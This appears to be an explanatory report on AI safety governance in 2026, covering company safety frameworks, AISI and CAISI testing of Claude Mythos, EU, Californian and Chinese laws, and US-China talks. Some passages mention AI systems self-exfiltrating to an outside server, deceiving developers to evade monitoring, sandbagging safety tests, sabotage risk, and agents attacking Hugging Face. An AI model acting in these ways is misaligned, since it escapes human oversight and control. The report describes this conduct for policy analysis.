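A company can change its framework, so it rarely needs to break it. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed it to release a model only if the model's risk after safeguards scored "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if the score was "high" or lower. In 2025 OpenAI replaced those limits with its own judgement of whether the safeguards are sufficient. It had also assigned the earlier scores itself, so they were not an independent check, but they would have made a breach easier to spot.

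Anthropic removed a threshold from its rules just as its models were approaching it. On 10 February 2026, it said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, which was then its next threshold for AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the rules removed that threshold and left only a much higher one. If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had brought the risk of the model pursuing its own goals down to an acceptable level. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

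Anthropic has also loosened its commitments in smaller ways. In 2024 it completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, it exempted itself from protecting its models against sophisticated insiders. Each change had a plausible explanation, and some later ones made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, it gave its trustees the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. But a rule offers limited protection if the company can loosen it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

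Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, went further, arguing that OpenAI's text doesn't guarantee even one practice for reducing risk. Everything OpenAI did in 2026 is compatible with this, because although it did a great deal about Astra, its leaders could have reached a different judgement under the same rules.

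Outside review could help, but Anthropic's policy requires it only when the trustees ask for it, or when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the Risk Report leaves out important information. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but this does not cover whether its conclusions about safety were right. The evaluators it admitted in October have wider access than either arrangement requires.

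In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, published an independent expert panel's grades for eight AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than today's. The panel gave these grades before Anthropic withdrew its promise and before either company paused its training.

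## Government testing of advanced AI models

Britain and the United States each founded a public body in 2023 to test advanced AI models, so companies are no longer the only judges of their own products. Both bodies have expert staff, but neither can make a company hand over a model, fix it or delay its release. The US government did order Anthropic to take two models offline in 2026, though its testing centre seems to have had little influence on the decision.

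### How a government tests a model

A public testing body first has to obtain the model from the company, preferably before release. Its staff then measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. They report weaknesses to the company, which can fix them before customers get the model, and they tell ministers about dangers the country should prepare for.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave AISI early access, according to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI had been testing the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, so it could compare this one with earlier models. It published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

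The simpler tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level challenges, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Each challenge tests only a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps across many computers.

AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. These figures imply that its seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps, still more than Opus 4.6's average.

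Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even a modest rate would matter to an attacker who can keep trying, since a 30% rate would give a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A real attacker might not get ten attempts, because a failed one could alert the network's defenders.

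The simulation had no such people and lacked some common security software, and there was no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once somebody had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The testers had also told the model to attack, so the result is evidence of what a criminal could do with the model, but very little evidence of whether it would attack anyone without instructions.

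In other ways the test may have understated the danger. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the model's performance was still improving near that limit. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about how well it could attack the equipment itself.

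In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. AISI was already building harder simulations with active defences, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported. Without them, AISI would soon have had trouble telling the best models apart. A testing body therefore needs enough money to keep replacing its tests as well as run them.

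### Money and staff

AISI belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans, DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. It described the later funding as enough "to maintain current operations", but the money may fall short because the annual sum is lower than in 2025/26 and doesn't rise with inflation, while the models become more capable and the tests more complicated.

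A year later, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised AISI an additional £120 million in the October Budget to test new systems and develop technical standards. The Treasury didn't say how many years the money would cover, though it gave a three-year period for another institute's extra funding. The trade association techUK confirmed the sum after the Budget in *Budget Bytes* (2026), but didn't give a period either. If AISI receives all of it by 2029/30, its planned funding for the four years will rise by half, from £240 million to £360 million.

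The American centre, CAISI, is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The loan probably explains why comparisons of the two bodies' funding differ. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which counts only the $10 million, puts the ratio at about eight to one. A columnist in Mint called AISI the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. The imbalance is odd because most leading AI companies are American.

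Staff numbers are less certain. In 2025, McAleese counted 75 people at AISI and 10 at CAISI, but Transformer reports only that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If AISI had 75 people, its budget would be £880,000 per person. Either the count is too low or much of the money goes to computing and external research grants, and probably both.

| | AISI | CAISI, later CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
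| Country | United Kingdom | United States |
| Year founded | 2023 | 2023 |
| Parent department | Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce |
| Recent annual funding | £66 million in 2025/26 | $10 million in 2026, or about $15 million with the loan |
| Staff in McAleese's 2025 count | 75 | 10 |
| Can it demand a model from a company? | No | No |
| Can it block a release? | No | No |

### Expertise and authority

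AISI and CAISI have the expertise to discover that a model is dangerous, but they can't order its developer to fix it or keep it off the market. Unlike regulators in the European Union, they can't impose penalties on developers.

CAISI has talented staff, but nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to them. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, and Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington. Transformer wants a stronger CAISI, which is unsurprising given that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. But its description of the centre's legal position is easy to check, and members of Congress from both parties have tried to strengthen that position.

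One advantage of relying on voluntary access is that a company may share more with a body that can't punish it. But a tester who wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, as Anthropic's outside evaluators do.

AISI has no more legal power than CAISI, but it seems to have more influence. Transformer reports that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately. AISI is also better connected within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

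AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on protecting their computers. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended prompt security updates, strict control over who can use a system, and detailed activity records. These measures help against a model that is good at attacking weak networks, and AISI can recommend them without legal power over Anthropic. They would help much less if AISI found a danger that only the developer could remove. The government would then have to persuade the company or find a law that applied.

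In the US, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of setting a classified threshold for hacking ability and deciding which models meet it. The government asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days of access before they give the models to selected partners.

The NSA has far more money and influence than CAISI. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the arrangement because the same official sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The paper proposed giving part of the work to federally funded research centres that take no money from AI companies. This would take some extra time, but would provide a second opinion without making the tests public. The scheme would still be voluntary.

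### How the White House bypassed CAISI

CAISI began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The centre continued to test models. Its more serious difficulties began in April 2026.

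That month the centre got a new director, Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then became acting director as well, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

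In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without saying why. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The companies and officials could still receive the results, but members of Congress and independent researchers could no longer see what the centre had found or whether anyone had acted on it. In August Congress started asking for an explanation.

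The administration bypassed the centre most obviously when it acted against Anthropic. Over the summer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to take down two of its most powerful systems, Mythos and Fable, because of security concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *Kirsten Davies set to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director*. The Commerce Department used export controls, which govern what technology companies may supply to foreigners.

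CAISI is part of the same department and seems to have run its own tests only days before the shutdown. Yet Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people close to Trump, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Politico named seven officials who took part in the early discussions, and none worked at CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, but Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. The centre also played only a marginal role when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it.

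The episode shows that the US government can stop a company from offering a model, even though its testing centre can't. That is more power than most people would have expected in 2022. Such a decision reasonably belongs to senior officials, since it affects trade, national security and a very large company, and technicians have no mandate to weigh those things. But the officials need good evidence about the model, and they seem to have made little use of the people whose job was to supply it. Outsiders can't tell whether the shutdown prevented a serious danger or was an overreaction, partly because the administration had stopped publishing the centre's assessments.

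By October the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October CNA, citing the news website The Information, reported that the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official said the move would fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

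It is unclear whether the plan went ahead in full. In November, according to ABC News, two former officials said anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff could alter or suppress findings inconvenient for the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and more attention would have been useful in the summer, when the important discussions took place without the centre.

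Influence that depends on particular officials can also disappear quickly. The White House removed Cairncross later in November. Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials, a person familiar with the decision said, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Cairncross had spent much of his career at the Republican National Committee, and senators had questioned his lack of cybersecurity experience before confirming him. He had nevertheless helped lead the government's response to Mythos, while CAISI's specialists had a minor role.

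In October the centre helped two security agencies write voluntary guidance for AI companies on handling accidents during training and testing. Later that month the company Scale AI published a test it had developed with the centre, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and Scale tried it on about 30 models. The models usually answered a question even when they identified that it might be dangerous.

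### The bill to make CAISI permanent

The executive branch created CAISI without an act of Congress, so a president could close it or change its purpose without one. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act to give CAISI a permanent legal basis. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

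The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress gave the centre in 2026. It would also order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more money and powers. Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or War Department, because Commerce's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with warning about profitable products. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI continue its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

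Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million a year, the sum he and the Democratic representative Lori Trahan proposed for 2027 to 2029 in a much larger draft bill. FedScoop covered that draft in June in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. At a hearing in July, he argued that better models would make the centre's work more important, and cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources, because the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

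A safety specialist might cost a leading company roughly $650,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 15 people for a year, $20 million for about 30 and $100 million for about 150. The centre can hire some people for less because they believe in the work or want a few years of government experience. But even 30 people would struggle to test every important model for several dangers while also building new tests.

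Accounts differ on why the committee settled for $20 million. FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered a $100 million amendment but withdrew it because he couldn't yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources said a procedural rule blocked larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them, because the bill couldn't exceed a $20 million ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. Obernolte may have raised the amendment knowing it couldn't pass.

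Neither sum would give the centre authority over companies. The larger draft would have gone a little further by having the centre license private auditors, whom the biggest developers would have had to hire, but the developers could still have ignored the auditors' recommendations. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department would have to consult Commerce officials first, so CAISSI's findings might reach the person making the decision, but the bill would keep expertise and authority in separate departments.

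Obernolte's bill made little progress after June. It was one of eleven AI bills split from the larger draft, and none of those approved in committee had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December, but no vote seems to have taken place by early that month. By then much of Congress's attention to AI had turned to a spying scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and to restrictions on chip exports, both described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

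If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session begins in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, has said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. AP noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that Trump has resisted measures that might hold back the AI industry. But his science adviser has supported giving the centre a permanent legal basis and more money, so this proposal may have a better chance than one that puts new duties on companies.

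## Laws and international agreements

Some governments no longer depend on voluntary access to learn about dangerous models. The European Union and several American states require the largest AI developers by law to report on the risks of their models, and China makes companies register public AI services before launch. Most of the Western laws require a company to explain how it will handle a danger but let it decide whether to release the model. The main exception is that the European Commission can order a model off the EU market. None of the main international arrangements lets one country check what another is building.

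### The main laws in outline

The European and American laws identify the most capable models by the number of computing operations used to train them. This is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it in advance.

| Law | Who is covered? | What must they do? | Who checks? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Developers that offer a model trained with over 10^25 operations in the EU | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
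| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Roughly the same large developers | Similar duties, but with 72 hours to report an incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
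| China's generative AI measures | Companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China | Assess security, register with the regulator, control content | The Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits from 2028. California only requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, so a company can report that it used none.

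### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

EU legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the Commission's 2021 proposal before they adopted the AI Act. The rules include extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", and the Commission presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does. That threshold is low by current standards. The AI Futures blog, run by a forecasting group, noted in 2025 that the Commission planned to raise it over time. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue to the AI Office that the model is too far behind the leading ones to need the extra rules.

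The Act describes the duties only in general terms, so thirteen independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill in the details. Companies don't have to follow the Code, but those that comply with the Act in another way can expect closer scrutiny. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to Meta.

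The Code requires more than the companies' own frameworks did when it was published. A signatory must consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each one, it must write detailed scenarios of how its model could cause harm, which no company was publicly known to have done before. It must test both what the model can do and how it tends to behave, including whether it deliberately performs badly on safety tests. Independent evaluators must also examine the model, unless it is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

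The AI Office receives the results within about three weeks of release, along with the company's forecast of when its models will reach the next danger level. That forecast may be the most useful document for a government that wants to prepare, because few people can predict this better than the company.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined $600 million. The Commission has held these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly it will use them.

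The Code requires a company's tests and safeguards to be "at least state-of-the-art", which roughly means as good as those of its peers. It sets no fixed standard of safety. The AI Futures writers hoped this would let the EU make other companies follow when one improved its practices. But if competition led all the companies to relax their practices together, the standard would probably fall too.

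A bigger gap is that most reporting depends on a company offering its model in Europe. The AI Futures writers expected companies close to AGI to keep their best models for their own research, because the models would be worth more there than they could earn from customers. The AI Office would then receive no reports on the most dangerous systems, and a fine based on revenue would do little to deter a company that had almost stopped selling anything. They hoped the safety teams and working relationships built under the Code would survive, and that the US government would have access to its documents in an emergency.

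### California's SB 53 and the laws on auditors

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that an AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

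A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. The legislators acknowledged that the major companies already published such frameworks voluntarily, but a company can now be liable for breaking its own rules or making misleading statements about them.

But the company still writes the rules, including its own danger thresholds, and can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require the justification to be good, and it was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

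California's reports are public, while the EU's go to regulators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out. Independent researchers can therefore check the Californian reports for mistakes, although companies may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details. EU regulators can see more, but the public has to trust them to act.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's rules largely leave out. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it sets, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The summaries are confidential, and SB 53 gives the office no power to stop the use of a model it considers dangerous.

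In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws. SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in a statement from his office that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

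The final text of SB 813, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), rules out any requirement that developers hire a verifier. An audit could still help a company in court, since a judge or jury may consider it when deciding whether the company was at fault, but it wouldn't settle the case. The law may be more useful later, because a state that wants to make audits compulsory first needs a way to identify competent auditors.

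### China's rules

Since August 2023, China has regulated generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Before a company offers a chatbot to the public, it usually has to assess the chatbot's security and register with the Cyberspace Administration. The rules don't apply to companies that use a model only for research or don't offer it to the mainland public.

The testing is mainly about content. Under the technical standard for these assessments, a company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, including undermining the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Separate rules in force since September 2025 require companies to label AI-generated content.

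Chinese regulators can therefore block a product before launch, which neither California nor New York can do. They have used that power mainly to control what chatbots say. A Chinese company could meet the content rules with a model that was dangerously good at hacking, and could use an even more capable one internally without registering it. Companies already go through registration before launch, so the government could add checks for catastrophic risks to that process.

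### One new model under each law

Suppose an American company with $20 billion in revenue plans to release a model on 1 March 2027. The model has 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and learns from 30 trillion tokens of text. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter and token, which gives:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

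Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is nine times the European threshold but just below the Californian one. The company then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts later training towards the total, which is now 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is also covered in California.

Before training starts, the company can predict that the run will exceed 10^25 operations, so it has two weeks to notify the European Commission. If it has signed the Code, it then has four more weeks to finalize its European safety framework. California also requires it to publish a framework. One document could meet both requirements if it covers manipulation, which the Code requires but California's list of catastrophic risks omits.

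Before release, the company tests the model and, for Europe, brings in outside evaluators. For California, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments by 1 March. It can include this summary in the technical document that companies normally issue with a new model. New York requires similar information. The company should send a fuller report to the EU's AI Office by about 22 March. It would have to pass the content tests and register before offering the model to the Chinese public.

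**After an accident.** On 10 May the company finds that the model has copied itself to an outside server, but nobody is hurt. Under the Code it has five days, until 15 May, to report this. New York's deadline would be 13 May if the event met the state's definition of an incident. In California the company might not have to report it, because loss of control counts as an incident there only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If the company decides that this happened, it has until 25 May to report it.

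**Every year.** The company reviews its framework for California. From 2028, if Illinois' law covers it, it also needs an independent audit.

The company does not need permission at any stage to release the model in Europe or the United States. If its tests show that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company decides what to do under its own framework, unless the Commission intervenes. Even if the company meets every deadline, a delay caused by a serious safety problem can cost it far more than the fine for breaking a state law. California's maximum penalty for a single violation is 0.005% of the company's annual revenue.

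### The White House Accord

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments to laws. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press. The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that breaks it faces no penalty.

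The accord's provision for an outside auditor goes further than anything in SB 53, but a company could dismiss its auditor or define the audit narrowly without breaking any law. The accord may still have some effect, because investors and journalists can ask each company to name its auditor, and a false public claim to have one might count as deceptive business conduct.

### What Congress has done since the November elections

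By early December Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. The main AI-related law it had passed since the elections speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). New data centres will need plans to pay for the extra electricity they use or to build their own supply. This protects households from higher bills but also speeds up AI development.

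Members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues describe one proposal that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese users from accessing them remotely. Such limits might slow Chinese developers but would not make American models safer. Negotiators were still working on the final bill when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

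The most developed safety proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would require incident reports, safety assessments and independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". American testers lack this power, which the secretary would hold even over unreleased models.

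Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include being able to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running despite attempts to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion were enough, some models already on sale would probably qualify.

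Trump could veto any such bill. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats from January. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, calculated that a united Democratic party would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so by his count Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

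Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and shutdown mechanisms might attract that much support, but rules strong enough to slow the AI race would not. He also suggests attaching measures to bills that Trump can't easily veto, such as the defence bill, and making company staff testify under oath about their safety tests. Neither would give the government lasting power to stop a dangerous model, though sworn testimony could reveal test results that companies chose not to publish.

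### The fight over state laws

Trump and parts of the AI industry want to override state AI laws, but Congress has not agreed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Trump signed an order in December 2025 that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state laws in court and cut some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal rules can displace conflicting state laws.

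Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Pressure can still lead a state to weaken its law before a court decides. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

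The FRONTIER Act covers risk transparency, audits and incident reports for AI developers. The draft released in June would have blocked new state duties on developers in these areas for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep stricter rules but not weaker ones. Obernolte hadn't accepted the change by the end of November.

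A federal floor can be hard to apply when a state's law is stricter in one respect and more lenient in another. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were ten days, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand and California's 15-day deadline would be overridden. But if California also defined incidents more broadly than the federal law, someone would have to decide whether its rule was stricter overall. Courts might need years to settle such questions.

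The industry's main complaint is the cost of following many different laws. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that a single national standard would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The group's president, Matt Schruers, said at a debate that inconsistent rules would be especially hard on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

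This is a fair objection to fifty different rules on age checks or chatbots, but a much weaker one to laws such as SB 53, because small businesses don't train models of that size. SB 53 also lets California accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, so a company doesn't always have to report twice.

### Summits, the testing network and the UN panel

International work on AI safety has produced shared research and promises, but no inspections. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They also backed what became the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular review of the scientific evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At the next summit, in Seoul, companies promised to publish their safety frameworks.

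The summits then moved away from catastrophic risk. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, but the 2025 meeting in Paris was the AI Action Summit and the 2026 meeting in New Delhi was the AI Impact Summit. The US and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. The broader agenda gave poorer countries more reason to attend, since access to AI also matters to them, but it left less room to follow up on the promises made in Seoul. None of the summit declarations is legally binding.

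A network of government AI testing institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members including Britain, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. Members test the same models together to see how differences in method affect the results. This is useful preparation for any future agreement, because countries can't verify a limit on dangerous abilities if they measure those abilities differently. But members don't have to accept each other's findings, and China is not a member.

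China takes part in the United Nations' work on AI. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's opportunities and risks in a yearly report. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the US voting against. The report is supposed to inform policy without recommending any, and the experts have no right to enter a laboratory or see a company's unreleased models. They can help governments agree on the evidence, but they depend largely on what companies and researchers choose to publish.

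### The US-China dialogue

An agreement between the US and China would matter more than most others, because their companies build most of the leading models. Trump and Xi discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", but their descriptions were otherwise almost identical (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

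On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) in The Straits Times. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for closer coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

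Bessent then said that the two presidents had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quoted him describing this in two ways. In one version, a person must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the other requires a person's involvement only before a "major military operation" begins. The second version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had approved the attack. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included the agreement, so no text settles which version the presidents meant.

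None of this gives either country a way to check the other. The September announcements didn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one, and neither government seems to have published a procedure since. A government that had lost control of a secret military model would have good reasons to keep quiet, and the other government would have no right to inspect.

The dialogue could still help if an AI system attacks American computers from a Chinese data centre. Officials in Beijing could explain that nobody ordered the attack, and the Americans might believe them if the two sides had already worked together on smaller incidents. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Analysts told CNA that the new limits could strain the countries' fragile truce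 (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

### The case against binding rules

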